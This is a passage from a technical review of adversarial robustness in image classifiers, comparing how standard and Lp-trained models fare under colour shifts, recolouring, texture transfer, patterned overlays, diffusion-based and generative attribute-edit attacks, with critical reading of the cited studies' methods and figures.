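Hue is the most damaging single change for every model in the table, but on CIFAR-10 it damages standard and Lp-trained models about equally. Changes in brightness and contrast flip the predictions on three to six times as many images for the Lp-trained models as for the standard ones.

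The same pattern holds for attacks that include a pixel change. The TRADES model keeps 30.0% accuracy under combined hue, saturation and L-infinity changes, but 10.1% when brightness and contrast replace hue and saturation.

SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is a useful check because a digit's colour has nothing to do with which digit it is. On SVHN, hue shifts flip the predictions for only 2.4% of images with a standard WideResNet-34 and 4.0% with a TRADES model. Brightness shifts flip 3.4% with the standard model and 14.9% with the TRADES model. With all five changes applied in the optimized order, the standard model keeps 72% of its clean accuracy and the TRADES model keeps 38%.

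On ImageNet, by contrast, the largest gap between the standard and L-infinity-trained models comes from rotation, which is not a colour change. When Hsiung and colleagues added the changes one at a time, in a separate run from the one in the earlier table, the standard model kept 60% of its clean accuracy under hue and saturation together, and the L-infinity-trained model kept 54%. Adding rotation and brightness lowered these figures to 34% and 23%, and adding contrast lowered them to 28% and 14%. Part of the apparent weakness to colour shifts on ImageNet is therefore a weakness to rotation.

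The five changes do much more harm together than one at a time. An attacker who tried each change alone and kept whichever worked could flip at most 28.7% of the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's correct answers, the sum of its column. Chaining all five in the optimized order flips 53.6%. For the L-infinity-trained model, the figures are at most 51.3% for the changes tried alone and 75.5% for the chain.

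### Whether the attack was weaker on standard models

Some of the gap is an artefact if the composite attack has more trouble optimizing against standard models than against Lp-trained ones. The hue search is especially suspect. By the paper's step-size formula, each step turns the hue by at least 45 degrees, so the search can easily skip a narrow range of hues that would fool the network. The ten-step gradient attack on hue fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 14.4% of images, while Hosseini and Poovendran found that a single random hue shift fooled their VGG16 on more than 14%. VGG16 is probably the easier target, but ten optimized steps should still do better than one random shift.

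Hsiung and colleagues also tried a grid search over the five numbers, which broke fewer images than the gradient steps and needed more computation. When they optimized all five numbers at once instead of one after another, the attack was weaker too. On CIFAR-10, it made the standard ResNet-50 lose 30.9% of its correct answers and the L-infinity-trained one 46.3%. The L-infinity-trained model still did worse, but the gap was smaller than under the sequential attack.

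A year later, *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger search that allows up to eight changes in the chain and lets the same change appear more than once. A change that appears twice gets half its range each time, which keeps the total roughly within the original limits. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 20 random chains and runs for 20 generations, combining and mutating the chains that leave a VGG19 with the lowest accuracy for the smallest L2 change to the image. The chain it found for CIFAR-10 is rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness.

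Sun and colleagues then ran this chain, again optimizing the order, on five standard CIFAR-10 networks, including the VGG19. The networks kept between 19.2% and 27.7% accuracy under the original five-change attack and between 10.5% and 15.7% under the longer chain. On 500 ImageNet images, five standard networks kept between 0.3% and 4.8% under the original attack and at most 1.6% under the longer one. These figures are far below the 20.6% of Hsiung and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, even though Sun and colleagues ran the original attack with only two steps per change. Their networks were different and mostly less accurate before the attack, but the robustness of standard models to these shifts clearly varies a great deal, and some keep almost no accuracy.

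They attribute the improvement mainly to extra random starts, since each repeat of a change begins from a new random value. In their own test, the effect was small. A defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 61.6% with one rotation, 61.0% with two and 60.3% with three.

Lp-trained models also lose accuracy under longer chains. On a Fast-AT ImageNet model, the best five-change chain that Sun and colleagues' neighbourhood search found left 46.5% accuracy, and the best eight-change chain left 30.8%. The longer chain therefore removed about a third of the accuracy that the shorter one left, compared with between a third and nearly a half for the standard CIFAR-10 networks. Because the datasets and architectures differ, this comparison can't show how a matched pair of models would rank under the stronger attack. Hosseini and Poovendran's result suggests that both would fall to near-zero accuracy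 with enough tries. If so, the standard model would lead only under attacks of moderate strength.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, tested hue shifts without any search. They rotated the hue of ImageNet test images by ten fixed angles and averaged the accuracy of ResNet-34 models over them. The standard model scored 61.8%, against 73.9% on unaltered images, and an adversarially trained one scored 50.6%, against 66.0%. Of the 11.2-point gap between them on the rotated hues, 7.9 points were already there on unaltered images. The standard model kept 84% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 77%. This seven-point difference is close to the six points between Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet models under the hue attack, so the Lp-trained model's extra loss seems real but modest. A ResNet-34 trained on random Gaussian noise did not show this extra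 loss, scoring 0.8 points above the standard model on the rotated hues.

### Reliance on average colour and coarse patterns

One explanation is that adversarial training pushes networks towards simple cues such as an image's overall colour. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) tested this by replacing every pixel of a test image with the image's average colour. A network that ignores colour should do no better than chance on these single-colour images.

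On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a standard ResNet-18 scored 8.0%, while models trained against L2 changes of 0.5, 1 and 2 scored 16.7%, 15.6% and 17.6%. The L2-trained models had evidently learned some links between colours and classes, perhaps blue with ships and airplanes. This advantage almost disappears on larger problems. On ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.26%, and L-infinity-trained versions scored between 0.31% and 0.36%, with no steady increase as the training bound grew.

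In a second experiment, Carletti and colleagues drew a plain white, red, green or blue border around each test image. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and usually hides nothing important. L2-trained models still lost more than twice as many points of accuracy as standard ones, and their loss varied more with the border's colour. This variation suggests that colour matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate colour because a border also adds four long straight edges.

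Another explanation involves spatial frequency, or how quickly an image varies from pixel to pixel. Fine detail is high-frequency, and broad patches of light and colour are low-frequency. The pixel patterns used in adversarial training are mostly fine-grained, so a network can defend itself by ignoring fine detail and relying on broad patches. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) finds that adversarial training greatly reduces a network's sensitivity to high-frequency noise but barely changes its sensitivity to very low-frequency noise. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, cites several studies that find adversarially trained models more vulnerable than standard ones to low-frequency changes.

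Among Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 models, noise confined to the highest frequencies lowered the standard model's accuracy by 29.6 points and the adversarially trained model's by only 1.5, but the adversarially trained model lost more of its accuracy to hue rotation.

The two explanations largely coincide, because an image's average colour is its lowest-frequency component. Both fit the CIFAR-10 results. Adding 0.2 to every channel moves the average colour by almost 0.2 whatever the picture shows, and multiplying every channel by 0.7 darkens the average by 30%. A hue rotation moves the average much less when the picture is mostly gray or brown, and it leaves a gray average unchanged. A network that relies on average colour should therefore do worst, relative to a standard one, under brightness and contrast shifts, and those are the shifts that produce the gap on CIFAR-10. Neither explanation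 accounts for the gap under image rotation on ImageNet, since tilting a picture by ten degrees hardly changes its average colour or its broad patches of light.

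## Colorization, texture transfer and patterned overlays on ImageNet models

Rotating every hue in a photograph by the same angle often looks implausible, with green faces under a pink sky. ImageNet photographs are large enough for an attacker to use more careful methods, such as recolouring each object separately, adding the texture of a different object, or covering the picture with optimized fog or snow. Lp training clearly helps against many of the overlays. The evidence on recolouring and texture attacks is weaker, because researchers mostly tested defended ImageNet models on images built to fool a different network.

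### Recolouring through a colorization network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) bases its colour attack on a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness channel X_L of an image, a few colour hints X_ab copied from the original, and a mask M that marks where the hints go. It was trained on natural photographs, so its colours tend to look plausible and stop at the edges of objects.

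The attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance, leaves the lightness alone, and adjusts the hints and the mask:

$$M^*,\,X_{ab}^*\;=\;\arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}\; J\big(F(C(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big)$$

C is the colorization network, F is the classifier under attack, and J is a loss that decreases as the classifier's confidence in t increases. The attacker computes gradients through both networks and stops once the classifier predicts t and its confidence has stabilized.

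Changing the colorization network's weights instead of its inputs made the attack easier to optimize but gave unrealistic colours. Targeting "tench", a fish, turned the gray road in a photograph of a car blue, and targeting "golfcart" tinted images green. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifier had linked tench with water and golf carts with grass.

To keep the colours believable, the attack preserves the colours of things with one likely colour, such as a road, but can recolour things that come in many colours, such as an umbrella. It sorts the original's pixels into eight groups of similar colour and ranks the groups by how uncertain the colorization network is about them. It then places 50 hints with the original colours in the k groups with the least uncertainty. A larger k keeps more of the original colours, which limits the changes the attacker can make.

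### Transferring texture

The texture attack changes the pixels directly, until their statistics resemble those of a photograph from class t. It measures texture with VGG19, whose layers respond to an image with feature maps. Each map records where in the image a certain pattern, such as diagonal stripes, occurs. Multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products gives

$$G^{m,n}_{ij}(I)\;=\;\sum_p f^m_{i,p}(I)\,f^n_{j,p}(I)$$

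where f^m_{i,p} is the strength of pattern i from layer m at position p. (Layer n has a lower resolution, so the attack first enlarges its maps to match.) G is large when two patterns tend to occur in the same places, wherever in the picture those places are. The full set of these numbers therefore describes texture and discards layout. The attack minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_{(m,n)}\frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{ij}\frac{\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)-G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_t)\big)^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)\big)}\;+\;\beta\,J(F(I_v),t)$$

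Here I_v is the attacked image, I_t is the source of the texture, and C is the number of maps in layer n. The weight α is usually 250 and β 0.001. The attack runs for 14 optimization steps, or three rounds of 14, because longer runs make photographs look like paintings. Random texture sources left visible artefacts. The most natural results came from using the photograph of class t closest to the attacked image in the network's feature space.

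Texture transfer can change a classifier's prediction even without using the classifier's loss. With β set to 0 and α at 250, ResNet-50 returned the chosen class for 25% of the images. The paper reports 96% to 99.6% for larger values of α, but it gives the same figures for β = 0.0001, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

### Results on defended models

The colorization and texture transfer attacks almost always succeed when the attacker has access to a model's gradients. They were tested on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG19, all without adversarial training, using correctly classified photographs from ten dissimilar ImageNet classes. At least 99.7% of the recoloured images and 98.0% of the retextured ones were classified as the attacker's chosen class.

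The defended models faced an easier test because Bhattad and colleagues built the images against an undefended ResNet-50. They then passed the same images to other models, or compressed them as JPEG files before returning them to the ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of images that still succeeded.

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | After JPEG compression | On a standard ResNet-152 | On an adversarially trained ResNet-152 |
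|---|---|---|---|
| Small L-infinity change | 12.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Recolouring, hints in 1 group | 52.3% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Recolouring, hints in 2 groups | 46.6% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Recolouring, hints in 4 groups | 42.6% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Recolouring, hints in 8 groups | 38.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Texture, α = 250, one round | 32.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| Texture, α = 1000, three rounds | 35.2% | 22.3% | 6.9% |

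Adversarial training had no consistent effect on the success of recoloured images, but it cut the success of retextured ones by roughly 70% to 80%. Bhattad and colleagues describe the recolourings as smooth and low-frequency and the texture changes as mostly high-frequency, so the contrast fits the evidence that adversarially trained networks ignore fine detail and rely on broad patches of colour.

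The low numbers in the last column are weak evidence of safety, because the attack was not adaptive. These figures also seem to leave out images that the model put in a wrong class other than the one the attacker chose. The caption calls the percentages misclassification rates, but the table lists 1.2% for Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue search, and the text describes that number as the search's success rate at reaching a chosen class.

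### Realism and the original label

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 online workers pairs of images, one attacked and one original, for three seconds each and asked which looked more realistic. A score of 0.5 means that people could not tell the two apart. Recoloured images scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and retextured ones between 0.406 and 0.433. An L-infinity attack scored about 0.50 at its usual size, but 0.332 when the researchers enlarged it until its largest change to any channel value averaged 0.347. For recolouring with hints in four groups, the largest change averaged 0.448, nearly 29 times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255, yet the images still scored 0.473.

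The scores depended heavily on the subject of the photograph, so small differences between attacks mean little. Even when the L-infinity changes were small, workers preferred the altered image to the original 75% of the time for mergansers, a kind of duck, but only 27% of the time for photocopiers.

The workers also did not label the images. The original labels probably still held, since the ten classes included tarantula, umbrella, pretzel and golf cart, which no plausible recolouring would make look alike. Using the same attacks between similar ImageNet classes would require a labelling study to check the labels.

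### ColorFool

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours objects separately without using gradients. A segmentation network first finds people, vegetation, water and sky. The attack leaves people unchanged, shifts the other three only within natural-looking colour ranges, and may give the rest of the picture any colour. Lightness stays fixed. On try n of at most N, the attack multiplies random colour shifts by n/N, so the early tries are mild, and it stops when the prediction changes.

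On ImageNet, this changed the prediction of a standard ResNet-50 for 91.7% of images. The test on defended models used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110. One defended version used a loss called PCL, which pushes the network's internal representations of different classes apart, and another added adversarial training on L-infinity changes. These are the percentages of images for which each attack succeeded:

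| Attack | Standard | PCL | PCL and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation search | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

The defenses halved the pixel attack's success rate but did not reduce that of recolouring. Hosseini and Poovendran's search worked better on the adversarially trained model, as the composite attack did on Lp-trained models. The defended network was not very strong, since the L-infinity attack still fooled it half the time. But ColorFool can shift colours across their whole range by its last attempt, and there is little reason to expect a better Lp-trained network to withstand that.

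Shamsabadi and colleagues scored the images with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. ColorFool's ImageNet images scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. NIMA doesn't measure whether an image still fits its label, though, and the four special categories protect few ImageNet objects. A goldfinch belongs to none of them, so the attack may give it the blue of an indigo bunting, another ImageNet class.

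### Overlays and the ImageNet-UA score

Fog, snow and noise patterns are easier to compare across models, because an attacker can optimize them directly against each one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, did this with a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100 and tested them against six attacks that L-infinity and L2 training do not include:

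- Fog adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog.
- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes.
- Gabor overlays striped noise and adjusts properties such as its orientation.
- JPEG changes the numbers that encode the image in compressed form.
- Elastic moves pixels, as StAdv does.
- L1 limits the sum of all the changes to channel values.

Each attack takes 200 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

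Raw accuracies would make a weak attack look like a success for the defense. The benchmark therefore divides a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack achieves. For attack A at strength ε, Kang and colleagues call the latter ATA(A, ε), and the model's score against A is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)\;=\;100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

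The six strengths ε₁ to ε₆ run from barely harmful to severe. Suppose models trained on fog reach accuracies of 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30% at these strengths, a total of 370. A model that reaches 80%, 60%, 30%, 12%, 3% and 0% totals 185, so it scores 50. This means that its total is half that of models trained on the attack, not that it classifies half the images correctly. The model's overall result is the mean of the six scores.

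The range of attack strengths ends where even a model trained on the attack falls below 25% accuracy, or where the images begin to confuse people. Some labels may therefore be doubtful at the highest strengths.

### Fitting one bound too closely

The training bounds below are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. An L2 bound of 2400 lets an attacker change every channel value of a 224 by 224 image by about 6.

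| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against L2 | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
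| L2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Up to a bound of 4, L-infinity training improves everything except clean accuracy. Between 4 and 32, the score against L-infinity changes rises from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean over the unseen attacks falls from 42.3 to 31.8. The score against L2 changes falls even faster, from 73.6 to 41.9, although these are also small pixel changes. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network starts to fit the shape of the L-infinity bound. It learns to cope with a moderate change in every value, but becomes less robust to attacks that change some values a lot and others hardly at all. Someone who measured only L-infinity robustness would pick a bound of 16 or 32 and get a model that resists unseen attacks worse than one trained at 4.

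Lower clean accuracy explains part of the decline. As the bound rises from 4 to 32, clean accuracy falls by 16% and the mean score by 25%, both in relative terms. The L2 model with a bound of 4800 has even lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, and a mean score of 50.5.

L2 training generalizes better and loses less clean accuracy for the same result. The L2 model trained at 1200 has 82.3% clean accuracy and already beats every L-infinity model. The best L2 model, trained at 2400, improves on the standard model against every attack except fog. Fog is the smoothest of the overlays, so this failure resembles the weakness to brightness and contrast shifts on CIFAR-10.

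L2 training more than triples the standard model's score, though it lowers clean accuracy by ten points. The paper's abstract is therefore too harsh on it in saying that current defenses provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". L2 training still falls well short of training on the attack itself, which usually scores above 80. Training on both bounds together raised the mean only to 50.9, and the best data augmentation without adversarial examples reached 23.2.

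### The 2023 revision and its colour attacks

The rewritten 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the original title but has 19 attacks and uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its score, UA2, is a model's unweighted average accuracy against eight core attacks at medium strength, so it isn't comparable with the earlier mean.

The larger suite includes a colour attack, HSV, and a texture attack, Texture. HSV changes hue, saturation and value pixel by pixel, with smoothing. Texture draws the object's edges in black and whitens everything between them, so it removes texture rather than transferring it. Both are among the eleven extra attacks that don't count towards the score, and the paper's tables break down accuracy only for the core eight. Fog, against which L2 training did not improve accuracy in the first version, no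 longer counts towards the score either.

HSV would in any case test only small recolourings. Its medium bound on ImageNet is 0.03, or about 11 degrees of hue if the scale runs from 0 to 1, whereas the composite attack can shift the hue by any angle.

Two core attacks also change colours. Glitch grays the picture, cuts it into horizontal bands and shifts the colour channels within each band. Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the image and optimizes their colours and borders. The table gives accuracy under these two and three of the others.

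| Model and training | Clean | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | JPEG | Snow | Gabor | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| Swin-base, standard | 85.3% | 16.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
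| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 39.0% | 30.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 19.5% | 25.8% |

Lp training raises the ResNet-50's accuracy under Glitch from almost nothing to between 12% and 14%, but a Swin-base, a newer architecture, does slightly better without adversarial training. The Lp-trained ResNet-50s fail almost completely under Kaleidoscope, which introduces large areas of new colour.

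Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 over L-infinity training because its average is higher, 13.9% against 10.0%. This advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack; over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%. The two L-infinity-trained models with newer architectures also do well against JPEG, so the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's 6.9% on that attack may be due more to that particular network than to L-infinity training.

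A further experiment applied the patterns at random, without optimizing them, to separate the effect of their appearance from that of the attacker's search. The standard ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 40.6%. All three kept between 73% and 77% of their clean accuracy. After optimization, the standard model kept only 2% of its clean accuracy, the L-infinity-trained one 18% and the L2-trained one 25%. Lp training therefore made it harder to find the particular patterns that fool the networks, but it didn't make the networks better at classifying images overlaid with random snow or stripes. This may also be why Lp training fails against hue shifts. An attacker with only a few numbers to set gains little from gradients, so resistance to gradient search offers little protection.

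For the revision, four people also labelled each image by choosing from a list. The majority label was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and the raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. Raters knew from the instructions that one of the listed labels was present, which made the task easier than choosing among a thousand classes. Even so, most of the models' errors on the core attacks are genuine. The study did not cover HSV or Texture.

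### Attacks that use diffusion models

Newer unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One method uses DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic form of this process backwards to find the latent, an array of numbers from which the model would regenerate a given photograph. The attacker then changes the latent slightly so that the regenerated image fools the classifier. Another method uses the classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) list eighteen diffusion attacks on image classifiers in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey mainly about language models.

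It is hard to predict from the older attacks how much Lp training helps against attacks that regenerate the picture from a latent. Lp training did help on ImageNet-UA, where the attacker ran a gradient search over many variables, and the latent also holds thousands of numbers. But a regenerated picture can change smoothly across a whole object, as a recolouring does, and adversarial training hardly reduced the success of the transferred recolourings. A fair test would have to optimize the attack against the Lp-trained model itself.

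It would also need people to label the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks by success rate, transfer to other models, number of queries, perplexity (a measure of how natural a text is) and ability to evade defenses. None of these measures whether people still give an image its original label. Human labels matter more here than for recolouring at fixed lightness, which preserves most outlines, because a diffusion model redraws the whole picture and can turn the object into a convincing member of another class.

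## Attribute edits made with generative models

In an attribute attack, the attacker uses a generative model to change named attributes of an image, such as hair colour, age or glasses in a face, or the time of day in a street scene. Lp training gave substantial protection in one set of face experiments and very little in two other studies. Training on attribute edits works better and does not seem to lower clean accuracy, though the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed these defenses.

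### How the attack works

The attacker needs a generator G that takes a photograph x and a list of numbers a, one per attribute, and returns the photograph re-rendered with those attributes. Raising the number for glasses, for example, adds glasses to the face. The attacker looks for

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;L\big(f(G(x,a)),\,y\big)$$

where f is the classifier, y the right label, L the loss, and A the range of settings that give believable pictures. G and f are both neural networks, so the attacker can run a gradient search over the numbers in a, as PGD does over pixels, while keeping them inside A. The search may involve only one to six variables.

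### Controls for glasses, age and nose shape

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a small convolutional network that labels faces as male or female. The faces came from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. Most of the attacks used Fader Networks, in which an encoder learns to compress a face into a code that holds no information about the chosen attribute, and a decoder rebuilds the face from that code and the attribute value the user sets. The others used AttGAN, a similar editor that handles many attributes at once.

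They attacked 500 test images with gradient steps and compared the results with those of a random search that tried ten settings per image and kept the worst.

| Attributes the attacker could change | Accuracy, optimized edits | Accuracy, worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
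| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Glasses, age, nose shape (three Fader Networks in a row) | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The main text reports a clean accuracy of 99.7%, but the appendix reports 95.6%. Either way, three controls were enough to defeat the network almost completely.

The last three rows show that the gradient search often missed edits that would have worked. An attacker who controls glasses, age and nose shape can change only the nose, so accuracy under that attack should be no higher than the 14% for nose shape alone, but it is 18%. With five AttGAN attributes, ten random tries beat the optimized attack by a wide margin. The accuracies under optimized edits are therefore loose upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

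Joshi and colleagues also report that their best attack lowered accuracy more than PGD, which left 26.2% accuracy at an equally large L-infinity bound. That bound was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, so PGD could replace most of the picture and should have reduced accuracy to zero. An attack by Carlini and Wagner did so at the same bound.

More controls should make the attacker stronger, and Joshi and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case. Suppose a linear classifier with unit weight vector w separates two Gaussian clouds of points with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ. If the attacker can move a point along k fixed directions, changing no coordinate by more than ε, the classifier's error is at most

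$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\langle w,\theta\rangle-k\,c\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where c depends on how the directions line up with w, and the term in brackets must not be negative. For a fixed c, the bound rises with k. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) likewise describes attribute attacks as much weaker than pixel attacks, especially when few attributes are available, and combines attribute edits with pixel changes to make a stronger attack.

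Joshi and colleagues tested no defended model.

### SemanticAdv

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, in which a network turns each photograph into a vector and accepts two photographs as the same person if their vectors are close enough. The attacker edits a photograph of one person to make the system accept it as a picture of someone else.

The edits come from StarGAN, a generator that can add or remove a facial attribute. Let E be its first half, which turns a photograph into a feature map, and D its second half, which turns the map back into a photograph. The attack computes the feature map with the current attributes c and again with one attribute changed, c_new, and then blends the two maps:

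$$\min_{\beta}\;\max\{\kappa,\,\Phi(x^*,x_{\text{tgt}})\}+\lambda\,L_{\text{smooth}}(\beta),\qquad x^*=D\big(\beta\odot E(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot E(x,c_{\text{new}})\big)$$

Φ is the distance between the vectors of the edited photograph and the target person's photograph, and κ is the distance at which the system accepts a match. The blending weight β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the feature map. L_smooth penalizes differences between the weights at neighbouring positions, which keeps the picture clean.

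SemanticAdv succeeds because it optimizes the many weights in β. With a threshold that wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people, it fooled a ResNet-101 on 100% of the photograph pairs. When Qiu and colleagues replaced β with a single number controlling how strongly the attribute changed, the success rate fell to 0.08%. Unoptimized edits also had a success rate of 0.08%, even when a photograph counted as a success if any of its 17 edits worked. A finely adjusted mixture of two hair colours therefore fools the network where a new hair colour alone hardly ever does, which makes the attack closer to a pixel attack restricted to plausible edits than to a change of hair colour.

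Edits that affect colour or the whole face, such as pale skin, succeeded more often than edits to local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth. At a threshold ten times stricter, some shape edits succeeded less than half the time.

Both defences did badly. A detector that looks for inconsistencies between a face's attributes and its predicted identity caught only 8% of the attacked images at a 10% false alarm rate, which is worse than flagging images at random. Qiu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to tell ten people apart while resisting L-infinity changes of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 93.3% for a standard model. Its accuracy was 46.7% under PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv, which cut the standard model's accuracy to 0%.

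The 10% accuracy is what random guessing among ten people would give. The experiment is also very small. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/30, which suggests a test set of 30 photographs, so the 10% may be three correct classifications.

### Attacks and training with StyleGAN

StyleGAN, which generates realistic photographs, gives the attacker a different kind of control. It builds an image from coarse to fine in up to 18 layers, each of which takes a vector of numbers called a style. When it generates bedrooms, the early layers determine the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and the late ones the colours and materials. Each layer also takes random noise, which affects only small details.

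Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, take a generated image and change its styles and noise by gradient steps until the classifier makes a mistake, usually within two to ten steps. They don't bound the pixel changes, so the step size and number of steps limit the edit. Their defense, generative adversarial training, trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They attack groups of neighbouring layers separately so that the training images include coarse, medium and fine edits, and they discard any image that needs more than ten steps because long searches give unrealistic pictures.

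The main test used LSUN, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene. A standard Inception-v3 network scored 88.9% on clean images and 0.0% under the StyleGAN attack. The table gives the accuracy of networks that Poursaeed and colleagues trained on different attacks. The perceptual attack can make any change with a small LPIPS distance.

| Training attack | Clean | StyleGAN edits | PGD | ReColorAdv | StAdv |
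|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 37.9% | 5.1% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 60.7% | 0.4% |
| StAdv | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 66.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 42.5% | 46.3% |
| StyleGAN edits | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 52.3% | 47.8% |

The PGD-trained model kept 47% of its clean accuracy under ReColorAdv, much like Lp-trained models on other datasets, but only 8% under StyleGAN edits. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, also did poorly. This method guarantees that the label stays the same under L2 changes up to a computed size. A smoothed ResNet-50 scored 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with edited noise and 21.7% on images with edited styles.

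Generative adversarial training performs very well here, but the results may overstate its robustness. It raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas training on PGD lowered it by 7.7 points, and the model kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD without training on pixel changes. Poursaeed and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or include any gradient-free attack in their comparison, so masked gradients could account for some of this resistance. The 78.4% accuracy under StyleGAN edits was measured against an attacker who takes few steps, and a longer search would probably lower it. On CIFAR-10, the same training gave 96.5% clean accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the standard model, and 76.4% under the attack.

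### Adversarial mixing

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, restrict the edits to parts of StyleGAN's input that should not affect the label. They split the input into z∥, which may determine the label, and z⊥, which does not, and put z⊥ in the usual min-max formula in place of the pixel change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\tilde z_\perp\in Z_\perp}\;L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_{i\parallel},\tilde z_\perp)),\,y_i\big)$$

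Here dec is the part of StyleGAN that turns styles into a picture. For CelebA, z∥ contains the styles of the first eight layers and z⊥ contains those of the other ten, which mostly control colour. The attack replaces a photograph's z⊥ with that of a random generated face, then takes gradient steps that move each style value by at most 0.03. Training uses five random faces per photograph with seven steps each, and testing uses ten faces with twenty steps each.

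Gowal and colleagues first had to find the styles that reproduce each real photograph. This took 2,000 optimization steps per photograph, or roughly 400 million for all of CelebA, though it only has to be done once. Poursaeed and colleagues call this process prohibitive for large datasets and avoid it by training on newly generated images.

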